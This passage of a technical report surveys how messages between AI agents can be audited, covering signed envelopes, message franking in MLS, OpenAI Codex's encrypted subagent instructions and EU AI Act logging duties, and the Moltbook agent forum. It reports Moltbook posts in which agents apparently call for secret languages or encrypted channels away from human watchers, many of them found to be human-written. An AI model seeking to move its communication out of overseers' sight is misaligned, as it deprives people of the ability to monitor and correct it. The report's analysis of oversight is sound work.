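Chapman warns that developers can easily leave out the third check because the second seems to cover it. Suppose Seller once sent Shipper a signed offer in another group. Shipper could forward it to Buyer as though Seller were making the offer now. The second check would succeed because the signature is genuine, even though Shipper, not Seller, sent this message. Atom itself lacked the third check at first, and Chapman lists it among the features added later.

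The fifth check stops the replays that plain MLS allows within an epoch. If "yes, 500 units" arrives twice with the same id, Buyer's software accepts it only once. The check matters most for messages with side effects, such as a payment authorisation.

The list in the sixth check must come from Buyer's own configuration and never from anything the sender controls. Chapman also advises Buyer not to tell a sender exactly why it rejected a message, since an attacker could use the answers to work out which purposes are on the list. The receiver needs separate confirmation to move money, even when the purpose is permitted.

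### What the recipient can prove later

Suppose the manufacturer denies that Seller ever offered 40 euros. The retailer gives an auditor the envelope from Buyer's endpoint log. The auditor reads the public key out of the issuer's DID, puts the object into its fixed form, and verifies the signature. The auditor needs no message keys, which Buyer should have deleted by then, and no help from Seller, the network operator or any other holder of keys. Chapman requires that verification work offline so that the evidence outlasts the issuer's service. The signature is part of the decrypted text, so a log of that text includes it.

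The proof shows only that somebody with Seller's key signed the offer. A court would need further evidence to link the key to the manufacturer and to show that the manufacturer had authorised Seller to offer that price. Seller also supplies the time of issue, and no outside clock confirms it. A thief who has copied the key can therefore sign an offer and date it last month, and a manufacturer that regrets a genuine deal could claim that this happened. Chapman recommends storing the key in hardware or software that does not allow anyone to export it, which makes both the theft and the false claim less plausible.

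The envelope is inside the MLS ciphertext, and the draft provides no key for a regulator, a model provider or a network operator. An outside auditor can therefore read only what a member chooses to hand over.

The auditor also cannot tell whether the member handed over everything. The ids must be unique but are not sequential, and an envelope contains no reference to the one before it. If the retailer submits nine of Seller's ten messages and leaves out the one withdrawing the offer, all nine signatures are still valid and nothing in those messages shows that a tenth exists.

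The signature also does not enforce the purpose. A recipient that has decrypted the price can use it however it likes. Chapman acknowledges this, but argues that the signed terms turn "an undetectable breach into an attributable one". This seems to overstate what the signature shows. Seller signed the offer, so the signature proves which limits Seller set, but not that Buyer received, accepted or later broke them. Someone has to discover the misuse by other means and, in a group of three, then work out which of the two recipients was responsible.

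### Expiry and the duty to keep records

A sender may set an expiry on an object. The recipient must reject the object if it has expired and may not keep it past its expiry, "save where an independent legal obligation requires retention".

This works against Chapman's other aim, durable evidence. Suppose Seller's offer expires after 24 hours and the retailer's finance department notices the odd price three weeks later. If Buyer's software followed the rule, the proof is gone, unless a law required the retailer to keep it. Chapman does not say which laws count, who decides whether one applies, or whether the sender should be told that its message was kept. A company's internal audit policy is not a legal obligation, so on a plain reading it would not justify keeping the message.

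The sender chooses the expiry, so Seller can decide how long Buyer may keep evidence against the manufacturer. The deletion rule applies only to recipients, so the manufacturer can keep its own copy.

Chapman cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as a reason for deletion, because it lets organisations keep personal data no longer than necessary. But the draft applies the same deletion rule to every envelope, whether it contains a patient's record or the price of 500 units. The signature stays valid after the expiry, so a recipient that keeps the envelope still has usable evidence, along with a signed statement that it should have deleted the envelope.

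### Message franking

Messaging apps for people already faced the problem of proving what an encrypted message contained. When a user reports a threat, the platform cannot tell whether the user made it up, because the platform saw only ciphertext. Message franking lets the platform's server verify such a report. Facebook introduced the method for encrypted chats in Messenger, and its *Messenger Secret Conversations* (2016) compares franking to stamping a message without reading it.

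It uses HMAC, a keyed fingerprint. Anyone who has the key and the data can recompute the fingerprint, and nobody without the key can forge it. For a message M, a random number N that the sender picks afresh each time, and a secret key K that only the server has:

```
commitment  T  =  HMAC( N, M )
server tag  R  =  HMAC( K, T and context )
```

The context consists of details such as the sender, the recipient and the time. The sender puts N inside the encrypted message and sends T next to it, where the server can read it. T reveals nothing about the message to the server, which does not have N. The server computes R and forwards everything to the recipient, whose app decrypts the message, recomputes T, and discards the message if the result differs from the T that was sent. A sender therefore cannot avoid accountability by attaching a false T, because the recipient would never see the message.

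To report the message, the recipient sends M, N, R and the context to the server. The server recomputes T and then R. If R matches, this message passed through the server from this sender at this time. To frame the sender, a recipient would have to find a different message with the same fingerprint or forge a tag under K, and both are infeasible.

Chapman's draft does not use franking. The two methods give an auditor different things:

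| | Signed envelope | Message franking |
|---|---|---|
| Who can verify the message | Anyone who has it | Only the server that holds K |
| Whose word establishes the time | The sender's | The server's |
| Can the sender deny it to outsiders? | No | Yes |
| After the service shuts down | Still verifiable | Not verifiable once K is gone |

Facebook intended the result in the third row. Only the holder of K can tell a genuine report from a forged one, so a leaked chat gives a newspaper or an employer no cryptographic proof that it is genuine. *SoK* (2023), a survey of content moderation for encrypted services, describes the drawback of franking as the loss of deniability towards the moderator, though deniability towards third parties remains.

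Businesses may value that deniability too. Buyer could show Seller's signed offer to a rival supplier and ask for a better one, and the rival could verify that the offer was genuine. With franking, the rival would have only Buyer's word. But deniability also hinders a court or regulator, which would have to ask the operator to verify the message and then trust the answer.

Expiring messages are also a problem for franking. Messenger hides a disappearing message at its deadline but waits a short time before deleting the text, so that the recipient can still report it. Facebook built this delay into the app, whereas Chapman's exception depends on each recipient's legal duties.

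### From one message to a conversation

Cryptographers gave Facebook's method formal definitions and broke the version Messenger used for attachments. They showed that a sender could craft an image the recipient could see but not report. Some later schemes let a recipient reveal only parts of a message, and others work in services that hide the sender from the platform.

Those schemes verify messages one at a time, as *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (2025) points out, but an auditor of a negotiation needs to verify the whole exchange. If Buyer reports that Seller wrote "agreed", the server can confirm the word and the time, but what Seller agreed to depends on what Buyer had just asked. The server's timestamps are an imperfect guide to what each side had seen, because they record when a message reached the server, not when the other side received it. The paper addresses how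 to verify whole exchanges, and stresses that the person who reports must be able to disclose the messages they sent as well as those they received.

The franking that WhatsApp and Messenger use assumes that the company carrying the messages also judges abuse reports, according to *Third-Party Moderation of Abuse Reports...* (Gregoire, Schell and Eskandarian, 2026). Other proposals separate the two roles. They are closer to the situation of an auditor of agents' messages, who would rarely be the network operator. All of this work concerns chats between people, and nobody has published a franking scheme for agents in MLS groups.

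### Franking in MLS groups

Franking has, however, reached MLS. The IETF's working group on chat between different companies' services, More Instant Messaging Interoperability (MIMI), has put it into its main protocol. In the IETF's *MIMI+MLS Protocol* (2026), one company's server acts as the hub of a chat room and the other companies' servers, the followers, relay messages to their own users. The formulas are nearly the same as Facebook's:

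```
franking tag  =  HMAC( salt, message with sender and room )
server frank  =  HMAC( hub key, franking tag and context )
```

The salt is a random value inside the message, like Facebook's N. The context contains the sender, the room and the time the hub accepted the message.

The working group made two changes to Facebook's scheme because a follower might be dishonest. First, the sender's MLS client in MIMI includes the tag in the data that the encryption authenticates, so a server that alters the tag makes the message invalid. Facebook's scheme doesn't tie the commitment to the ciphertext. Second, the hub signs its frank and the context. Every member can check this signature with a public key recorded in the group's shared state, and so detect a follower that changed the timestamp.

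MLS hides the sender of a message from the hub, so to frank a message the sender has to identify itself to the hub, though it can use a pseudonym. The recipient's client then checks that this name matches the one in the sender's credential. Franking therefore reduces privacy somewhat even if nobody reports anything, because the hub learns who sent each franked message.

Reports go only to the hub. A report can include several messages. The hub finds the salt, sender and room in each one, then recomputes the tag and the frank, as the IETF draft describes. An outsider with the public key can use the hub's signature to confirm that the hub accepted a message from this sender, in this room, at this time. Only the hub can confirm the message's content, because doing so requires the hub key.

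*More Instance Messaging Interoperability (MIMI)* (Mahy, 2026), an individual proposal from July, describes what could happen after a report is verified. The hub could propose removing the sender or alert the room's moderators. The draft adds a signal for clients to retract particular messages, or everything a sender has written since a given time.

The franking design is unfinished. *MIMI WG requests CFRG review of MIMI franking mechanism* (Mahy, 2025) was the third request in three months for the Crypto Forum Research Group, which advises the IETF on cryptography, to examine it. By April 2026, the protocol had reached version 06. According to its acknowledgments, three cryptographers had reviewed it and a fourth researcher had done a preliminary formal analysis. Its security section still contained a reminder to add a threat model. Like every Internet-Draft, that version expires after six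 months unless the group replaces it.

*Interoperable Symmetric Message Franking* (Ortega Pérez, Ristenpart and Len, 2025) defines what franking should guarantee when several providers carry a message and one of them misbehaves, and gives a construction that meets those definitions. Len is also one of MIMI's reviewers.

### Orange's proposal

Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), researchers at the telecoms company Orange, combine signed messages with monitoring in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*. They encrypt connections with TLS rather than MLS. Like Chapman, they wrap each message in a signed envelope so that an agent in the middle of a chain cannot alter it unnoticed. They choose a compact binary format because an intermediary that reads and rewrites JSON can change the bytes and break the signature.

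Budzyn and colleagues also propose zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An agent that delegates a task would attach a proof that the task fits the policy in its credential, and the receiving agent could check this without seeing the confidential inputs. An auditor could in principle check that a message followed the rules without reading it. However, the proof covers only the rules that somebody has turned into mathematical constraints. Budzyn and colleagues acknowledge that a hallucinated or malicious result still yields a valid proof if it conforms to the policy.

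The monitoring part of the proposal relies on readable data. It would record prompts, tool calls and messages between agents, and match them with what the machine did, such as opening files or network connections. AgentSight, an existing tool that the proposal describes, observes an agent from inside the operating system's kernel and captures what the agent exchanges with its language model. Unlike AGNTCY's toolkit, it does not require developers to mark functions in the agent's code, but whoever installs it needs control of the machine.

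Budzyn and colleagues call their study "primarily theoretical" and report no tests of the combined system. They leave open how much time and data the signed envelopes would add, and they expect that generating the proofs could cause unacceptable delays.

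## OpenAI Codex: instructions that only the vendor can read

An MLS group hides messages from the servers between the agents, but the company that runs an agent can still read whatever that agent sends and receives. In June 2026, OpenAI did the reverse in Codex, its tool for writing software. OpenAI can read the instructions that one Codex agent gives another, but the company running the agents cannot.

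Both agents work for the same customer and run on models hosted by the same vendor, which holds the key, so this is not end-to-end encryption between independent parties. Codex also does not use MLS to encrypt the instructions. The case still matters for auditing MLS groups because a deployer can only log what its software receives in readable form.

### The change and the models it affects

Codex users can have a main agent divide a large task among subagents. For example, OpenAI's *Subagents* describes reviewing a code change with one agent for security, one for bugs, and one for each of four other points. The main agent can start a subagent with a task, send it a message, or give it further work. Codex used to save all these instructions as readable text in the session history on the user's machine.

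On 5 June OpenAI merged a change that encrypts these instructions in MultiAgentV2, the second version of Codex's protocol for communication between agents. Instructions sent through the first version remained readable. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a blog about Codex, dates the first release with the change to 8 June. The 14 July release made MultiAgentV2 the default for the larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. The smallest, Luna, stayed on the first version.

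Reports conflict on GPT-5.5, an older model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*, users of GPT-5.5 could not turn encryption off for a while, but OpenAI has "apparently" since returned the model to the readable protocol. Vaughan's *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* still lists the model as forced to use encryption, but that entry is based on a bug report from 4 July and may describe how the model worked before this change.

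### One task from the main agent to the subagent

Suppose a developer at the retailer asks Codex to check a new version of Buyer's software, and the main agent hands part of the job to a subagent. *Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026), an article on the change, explains the path that such a task takes, and *Codex Is Still Open Source* also gives the log entries before and after. In outline:

1. The main agent's model, on OpenAI's servers, writes the task.
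2. The Responses API, the interface through which software uses OpenAI's models, encrypts the task and sends the ciphertext to Codex on the developer's machine.
3. Codex saves the ciphertext in the session history.
4. To start the subagent, Codex sends the same ciphertext back to the API.
5. The API decrypts it and gives the readable task to the subagent's model.

```
before:  "message": "Review the authentication changes and report regressions."
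after:   "message": (ciphertext)
```

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that each new message to the model includes the history of the conversation so far. The developer's machine therefore carries the task between two agents without being able to read it, much as a SLIM routing node carries an MLS message. Codex's client software is open source, but it contains no way to decrypt the task.

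The developer can still see most of the subagent's work, including when it started, which tools and commands it used, which files it changed, and what result it returned. The history also contains the short name the main agent gave the task, such as "check_login".

If the subagent deletes a file that Buyer needs, the log shows the deletion but not whether the main agent ordered it or the subagent misunderstood a sensible instruction. The first fault would require changing how the main agent divides up work, and the second would require changing how the subagent carries it out. A security team has a similar problem if it suspects that the main agent passed a password to a subagent that did not need it.

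One user on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, thought this was an odd thing to object to, since nobody reads everything an agent does anyway. Others replied that they read the session records after a failure to work out which part of their own instructions had caused it. The same seems true of auditing in general, since an auditor rarely reads a whole log but needs to be able to read the relevant line once something has gone wrong.

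Codex already had unreadable records before June. OpenAI also encrypts the model's reasoning and the condensed version of a long conversation that Codex uses when the full text no longer fits. The article on the change distinguishes these records from delegated tasks because a task directs another agent to act. The distinction is useful, although an investigator might want to read the reasoning too.

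### What OpenAI's documentation says now

OpenAI has since extended the arrangement from Codex to its API. As of late November 2026, the API guide lists a beta of the multi-agent feature for the whole GPT-5.6 family and for the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI describes the messages that agents send each other as encrypted and makes no exception for Luna. A developer who chose Luna in July to keep a readable record in Codex cannot assume that Luna will also provide one in the API.

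The guide's example also hides more than the July descriptions of Codex suggest. Both the task and the subagent's reply to the main agent are ciphertext. The developer can read the two agents' names, the direction of the message, and a setting for how much of the earlier conversation the subagent receives. If that setting is "all", the developer knows that the subagent had the conversation so far, much of which is readable. OpenAI's sample code also prints text that subagents write while they work. Summaries of the model's reasoning are unavailable when the feature is on.

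Subagents can start their own subagents, and OpenAI sets no fixed limit on the number of levels. At the third level, the developer can read neither the task an agent received nor the task that led its parent to create it. OpenAI publishes the general instructions it adds for every agent, so the developer knows the rules under which agents delegate, but not what they delegated in a particular case.

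OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes a managed service, launched in September, that runs agents on the software behind Codex. The service's technical reference, OpenAI's *Agents*, defines the content that agents exchange as "plaintext or encrypted". The format therefore allows a readable task, but the definition does not specify when a customer gets one.

### Access held by the model provider

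The difference from an MLS group is clearest party by party:

| Party | Codex with MultiAgentV2 | An MLS group that includes Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Ciphertext | Readable text, through its own member |
| Model provider | Readable text | Readable text if Buyer's model runs on its servers |
| Carrier of the messages | Ciphertext; the deployer's own machine is the carrier | Ciphertext |
| Court or regulator | Has to get the text from OpenAI | Can get the text from any member that kept it |

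A deployer in an MLS group can save each message once its own software has decrypted it, but Codex's deployer can't do this with the task because it never holds the decrypted version.

A company could end up with both kinds of encryption. Suppose the retailer uses OpenAI's multi-agent feature to build Buyer from a main agent that sets the terms and a subagent that negotiates with Seller. The retailer's endpoint log would contain Seller's offer of 40 euros and the subagent's acceptance, since these pass through Buyer's MLS client. The main agent's instruction on how much the subagent could pay would be ciphertext, so the finance department could prove what Buyer agreed to without knowing why.

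The retailer would depend on OpenAI for that instruction. The November guide describes no way for a customer to have a message decrypted and does not specify how long OpenAI keeps the keys. Customers on OpenAI's Enterprise and Edu plans can get Codex activity logs through a compliance service, but Vaughan notes that OpenAI has not disclosed whether those logs include readable tasks.

A month before the change, OpenAI (2026) explained how its own security team uses Codex records. When an alert reports something unusual, an AI system examines the user's original request, the tools Codex used, their results, and any approvals, and passes its analysis to the team. OpenAI argued that ordinary security logs show what happened but not why. The events it listed for export to a customer's own logging system include user prompts and tool results, but not messages between agents, which now contain part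 of the explanation for what a subagent did.

### Possible reasons for the encryption

OpenAI has not said why it encrypts these messages. The published explanations are conjecture.

Many users suspect that OpenAI wants to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Decoder considers this plausible because a main agent's instructions would be valuable training data. It cites recent suspicions that the Chinese company Zhipu AI distilled its GLM-5.2 model from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A contributor on Hacker News guessed that OpenAI trains its agents by having them work together, and so treats their instructions like raw reasoning. Another added that such training could make the instructions less and less like human writing. If so, an auditor might find even a decrypted log hard to follow.

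The Decoder finds a simpler explanation just as plausible. OpenAI's API already encrypts intermediate data so that the customer's software can store it and send it back later, and OpenAI doesn't have to keep readable text on its servers. This would explain why the task goes through the developer's machine, but not why the developer has to be kept from reading it. Codex stores the user's own messages on the same machine as plain text and could do the same with tasks.

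Encryption might also stop the customer's software from altering a task on its way to the subagent, though a signature would do that and leave the text readable. A wish to prevent distillation would explain the unreadable text better than the other guesses do, but not fully, because a rival can still collect the subagents' commands and code.

### The proposal for a readable audit copy

On 13 June, the user ignatremizov objected in *Regression*, a bug report on the code-hosting site GitHub, that the change had removed the readable record of tasks. *The Encrypted Delegation Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) identifies the user as Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat. Remizov did not ask OpenAI to give up encryption. Under the proposed fix, as Vaughan describes it, the main agent's model would supply each task twice, once encrypted for the subagent and once as readable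 text for the deployer's records. Codex would save the readable copy and send only the encrypted copy to the subagent.

Codex would also reject a task whose readable copy was empty and limit each message to 8 KiB, roughly 8,000 characters of English. Remizov wrote a modified version of Codex that lets an administrator choose between encrypted messages, encrypted messages with an audit copy, and readable messages.

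Vaughan argues that the proposal serves both sides because delivery stays encrypted. Whether it would serve OpenAI depends on why OpenAI encrypts the messages. If OpenAI wants to keep the text from companies that might train on it, a readable copy on the customer's disk would undermine that protection. The proposal has little downside for OpenAI only if the aim is to protect stored data or prevent tampering.

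It also leaves the auditor unable to verify the readable copy, because the model supplies that copy separately and Codex cannot decrypt the encrypted version to compare the two. A copy that is wrong or shorter than the real task would pass the check for empty text. Message franking avoids this problem in chats between people because the recipient's app discards a message that does not match its tag. Vaughan's account of Remizov's proposal includes no comparable check, so the deployer would have to trust the model and OpenAI's servers to make the copy accurate.

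Vaughan, citing the trade publication InfoWorld, reports that OpenAI said the protocol "remains under development", and that an OpenAI contributor declined the requested changes. In a later post, Vaughan (2026) writes that the bug report was still open on 27 July without an official response. The November guide still shows encrypted messages with no readable copy.

Some of Vaughan's suggested workarounds cannot recover the text. One is to save the prompts in which Codex asks for approval before it starts a subagent, on the assumption that they contain the unencrypted task. But by Vaughan's own account the task is already encrypted when it reaches Codex, so a program that intercepts it there would record ciphertext and the task's name. Another is to tell the main agent to write a summary of each task to a file before delegating it. The summary would be readable, but Vaughan concedes that the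 model may not always write one.

A more dependable method is to avoid the built-in subagents. The deployer's own program runs one Codex session, takes the result, and starts a second session with a task that the program writes and saves. The deployer then has the exact text of the task, but must build and maintain the coordination that OpenAI's feature provides.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

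Vaughan calls the encryption a compliance problem under the European Union's AI Act, which requires logs for high-risk AI systems. The three relevant articles use "provider" to mean the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, which may not be the company that made the underlying model.

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
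- Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep those logs for at least six months, to the extent that they are under its control.
- Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, again only for logs under their control.

Other laws can change the six-month period, and financial firms keep these logs as part of the records that financial regulation already requires.

A system is high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as selecting job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness or grading exams. It can also be high-risk as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that buys 500 units from a manufacturer fits none of the listed uses, and neither does a general coding tool. Vaughan considers it straightforward to argue that a coding tool is high-risk when a team uses it to write software for medical devices. The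 argument seems less straightforward than that, because the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, and a tool does not become part of a device by helping to write its software.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for the Annex III systems. Vaughan's post of 24 July still treats that date as the deadline, nine days away, but the post of 25 July reports that EU negotiators agreed on 7 May to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027. The later post is more specific, though a political agreement changes the law only once Parliament and the Council formally adopt it. Systems in regulated products have a later deadline than those in Annex III.

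Article 12 requires logs of events that help to identify risks, to monitor the system after its release, and to let deployers monitor its operation. It does not mention agents or messages between them. The level of traceability must be appropriate to the system's purpose, though Vaughan reads the article as requiring inputs, outputs and decision points sufficient for "full traceability". The article lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, whose logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

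Messages between agents could still fall under the general wording of Article 12. Suppose a company sells a hiring system in which a main agent tells subagents how to rank applicants. An instruction to mark down anyone with a career gap would be an event that helps to identify a risk, and a log that recorded only the resulting scores might not reveal it. The company could argue that the scores and the applicants' files are enough to detect the bias. Article 12 does not settle whether the company would have to log the instruction as well.

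If the hiring system used OpenAI's encrypted messages, it would also be unclear whether the logs were "under their control", because the company would have the ciphertext on its own disk but only OpenAI could decrypt it. Keeping the file for six months might satisfy the wording on retention without helping anyone monitor the system. Article 25 may offer a remedy. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the technical access the provider needs to comply, so a company could use it to ask OpenAI for readable tasks.

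In an MLS group, a deployer controls only its own endpoint log, so Article 26 would not require the retailer to obtain Seller's records even if Buyer were high-risk. The article could, however, override an expiry date set by another agent. Chapman's draft on signed messages lets a recipient keep an expired message only if an independent legal obligation requires it. For a high-risk system, Article 26 could impose that obligation for messages in its automatic logs. The Act would not provide this exemption for messages about Buyer's purchase of 500 units, because Buyer is not high-risk.

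## Moltbook: readable agent messages and the call for private ones

OpenAI's encryption in Codex stopped the companies that run agents from reading the agents' messages. On Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, anyone could read the public posts, but often nobody could tell who had written them.

Moltbook works like the forum Reddit, except that only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote, while people watch. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, had an AI write the site's code. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that many of the agents use OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the owner's computer and can reach the files and messaging apps there. According to the software developer Simon Willison, an owner enrols an agent by sending it a link to a file of instructions, which the agent installs. After that, the agent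 typically checks the site every four hours or more and decides whether to post. Its owner can also tell it at any time what to post.

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents five days after Schlicht started work, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. In March, Meta agreed to buy the site, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

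### Posts about private channels

In some early posts, agents complained that people were watching. Platformer describes a thread in which an agent objected that "the humans are screenshotting us" and others proposed a language only agents would use. In other posts, agents suggested an end-to-end encrypted platform where neither servers nor people could read what agents wrote. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared screenshots of a post whose author called for private spaces and complained that agents "perform for a public audience" whenever they coordinate.

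At least some of the best-known examples were fake. MIT Technology Review found that a person pretending to be a bot had written the post Karpathy shared, according to Business Today (2026). Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. In a message quoted in Live Science's *What is Moltbook*, Stewart wrote that two led to people marketing AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that did not exist.

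Stewart examined only three screenshots, so that result doesn't show that people wrote every such post. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, studied 226,938 posts and could not determine where the talk of secret languages came from. Posts on that theme fell from 0.75% to 0.48% of the total after a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents. Posts hostile to humanity fell further, to about a seventh of their earlier share. Li took the smaller decline as a sign that agents may have kept the secret-language theme going partly on their own.

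Even a post that an agent wrote unprompted would be weak evidence of a plan to hide. Language models learn from science fiction about conspiring machines and from forums where people often ask to continue in private messages, as Kahn (2026) explains in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*. A model is therefore likely to write a request for a private channel on a forum for bots.

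One agent announced that it had built an encrypted platform, but the site seemed to contain nothing, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agents Have Their Own Social Network Now*. HOL, which runs a registry of agents, advertises end-to-end encrypted messaging for Moltbook agents over the XMTP network. It says the agents do not need to manage any keys because its broker derives an identity for each one. If the broker holds the keys instead, HOL could read the messages despite the encryption.

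### What Wiz found

Moltbook already had private messages, which its server stored as readable text. On 31 January the security company Wiz told the site's maintainer that outsiders could read much of the database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site's web pages contained a key to that database. Publishing such a key is safe if the database limits what each visitor may read or change, but Moltbook had set no limits.

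Wiz found 4,060 private conversations between agents in Moltbook's open database. Some contained credentials for outside services, including OpenAI API keys. The database also held an access token for every agent, and anyone who copied a token could post and send messages as that agent. 404 Media separately reported that the database let anyone take control of agents on the site.

Outsiders could also change what others had written. Moltbook closed access to the private messages at 00:13 UTC on 1 February, but Wiz then found that it could still edit existing posts, and tested this by altering one. Moltbook blocked the edits about half an hour later. Wiz concluded that the flaw cast doubt on all posts, votes and scores from the time the site was exposed.

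An MLS delivery service would have stored those private conversations as ciphertext, so the same mistake would have exposed traffic data but no passwords. With Moltbook's database, an auditor could have obtained every conversation without asking any agent's owner. But the auditor could not have relied on the names attached to the messages, since a message under an agent's name might have come from anyone with its token.

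The registration figures were also unreliable. Wiz counted about 17,000 owners behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents each. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Huamani that Nagli's own agent had registered a million accounts. People could also post through the interface meant for agents, and the site could not check whether a model had written the text.

### Guessing authorship from timing

Li tried to separate agents from people by looking at when they posted. An agent that follows its schedule should leave fairly even gaps between posts, whereas an owner who steps in will disturb the pattern. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation:

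```
coefficient  =  standard deviation of the gaps  /  average gap
```

An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours has a coefficient of about 0.1, and one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has a coefficient above 1. Li applied the measure to the 9,838 accounts that had posted at least five times.

| Coefficient | Li's classification | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
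| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

These labels are less certain than the percentages suggest. An owner can write detailed instructions into an agent's configuration files and leave it to post on schedule. *When Agents Talk* (2026), another study of Moltbook, notes that such files can direct an agent to spread spam or manipulate others. Li's measure would classify that agent's posts as autonomous even though a person had decided what they should achieve. Conversely, if an owner switches off the computer at night, the interrupted schedule could make an agent's autonomous posts look human-directed.

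Li uses the shutdown as the main check on the method, but describes the return to activity inconsistently. In one passage, accounts with irregular timing returned first and made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours. In another, scheduled agents resumed before people did because nobody had to reconfigure them. But Li also says that Moltbook had reset every agent's token, so all owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

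The study is more informative about the limits of reading agents' posts. Li searched the posts for signs of human involvement, such as promotional language and phrases about completing a task. These signs had no significant association with the timing categories. Li suggests that the signs and the timing may reflect different kinds of human influence, but one or both may also be poor measures. Either way, an overseer with only the text could not have used those signs to predict which accounts posted irregularly.

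The same difficulty arose with four accounts that wrote nearly a third of the comments in Li's initial data. When several of them commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests a script working through a list. This was hard to detect from the text, because each account's comments were more varied than a typical account's. Li concluded that the four belonged to a coordinated operation that used many different prompts. Another 39% of all comments had no author's name.

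The blogger Scott Alexander connected an agent to Moltbook and saw it write posts much like the others, Platformer reports. Alexander controlled the agent, so he knew what it had received and written, while other readers had to infer authorship from the public record.

### What a signature would have added

Anyone with an agent's Moltbook token could write as that agent, and the exposed database contained these tokens. An MLS delivery service does not hold the private keys that clients use to sign messages, so someone who copied its whole database could not use it to sign an offer as Seller.

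Members of an MLS group get both the text and good evidence of which client sent it. Moltbook's readers had the text without that evidence. An outside overseer gets neither unless a member hands over its records. Durable signatures like those Chapman proposes would let the overseer verify those records.

A signature does not show whether a model or a person composed a message. An employee of the manufacturer could type an offer into Seller's software, and the client would sign it like any other. MLS would therefore have stopped strangers from impersonating Moltbook agents, but not owners from scripting what their agents wrote. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes MIT Technology Review, which described even the bot-written posts as "more puppetry than autonomy". This may matter less in a purchase than it did on Moltbook, because the retailer chiefly needs to know that the offer came from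 the manufacturer.

The retailer's finance department would find it harder to establish who on its own side authorised Buyer to pay 40 euros. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the attribution gap. A person's request may pass through a coordinating agent, a subagent and a search agent before a program acts on it. Even if each has a valid identity, there may be no record connecting the final action to a task that a person approved. Buyer's signature would prove that its client accepted the price, but not that the acceptance resulted from a request by the finance department.

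### A loan decided by four agents

Even when every record is genuine and readable, an overseer may struggle to explain a decision that several agents made together. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which four agents handle a $340,000 mortgage application in turn, and each saves its work in its own database.

| Agent | Main findings | Stated confidence |
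|---|---|---|
| Credit | Credit score of 738; debt payments at 32% of the income the applicant stated | 0.89 |
| Income | Verified income of $118,000 a year; debt payments at 35.3% | 0.92 |
| Property | House worth $398,000; loan at 85.4% of its value | 0.85 |
| Underwriting | Loan approved, with mortgage insurance required | 0.87 |

Six months later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, examines a sample of the lender's decisions. It wants evidence that characteristics such as race or religion did not influence them. The lender hands over all four sets of records.

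The examiner notices that the share of income needed for debts rose from the credit agent's 32% to the income agent's 35.3%. The examiner can easily confirm the second figure, since the applicant would owe $3,467 a month out of a verified monthly income of $9,833. If the credit agent used the same monthly debts, the applicant's stated income was about $130,000 a year, $12,000 more than the income agent could verify. The applicant may have exaggerated, or the two agents may have counted income differently.

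Both percentages are below the lender's limit of 43%, so the discrepancy alone would not have ruled out the loan. But the examiner cannot tell whether the underwriting agent noticed the discrepancy, because that agent's record contains the verified figure with no link to the earlier estimate. The records also do not show how the agent arrived at a confidence of 0.87, or whether a person granted an exception.

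The examiner can still reconstruct much of the decision by matching application numbers and comparing times. In the example, this takes 4.5 hours per application, compared with half an hour with a single linked record. For a sample of 500 applications, that is 2,250 hours instead of 250. The examiner still has to infer some of the connections. No agent's log shows that it looked at the applicant's race or religion, but the lender cannot fully document how the four decisions led to the approval.

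Nguyen and colleagues did not measure these hours. The scenario illustrates one entry in their catalogue of threats, which they compiled with help from generative AI and review by experts. The difficulty of connecting the records does not depend on the exact numbers, and it arises even though all four agents work for one lender and the examiner can read the records without decrypting them. If the agents belonged to four companies in an MLS group, the examiner would first have to obtain the logs from each company and then connect them.

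*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes systems used in regulated lending, in which one agent fetches documents, another interprets them and a third combines the results. Lenders must be able to give consumers the main reasons for a credit decision. To reconstruct those reasons, the developers had to record the messages between agents and treat them, not the calls to the model, as the main audit evidence.

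### Checking one record against another

Linked logs would help the mortgage examiner only if they were complete. The company under examination usually writes its agent's log, and may leave something out by accident or on purpose. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) therefore requires an independent record for comparison.

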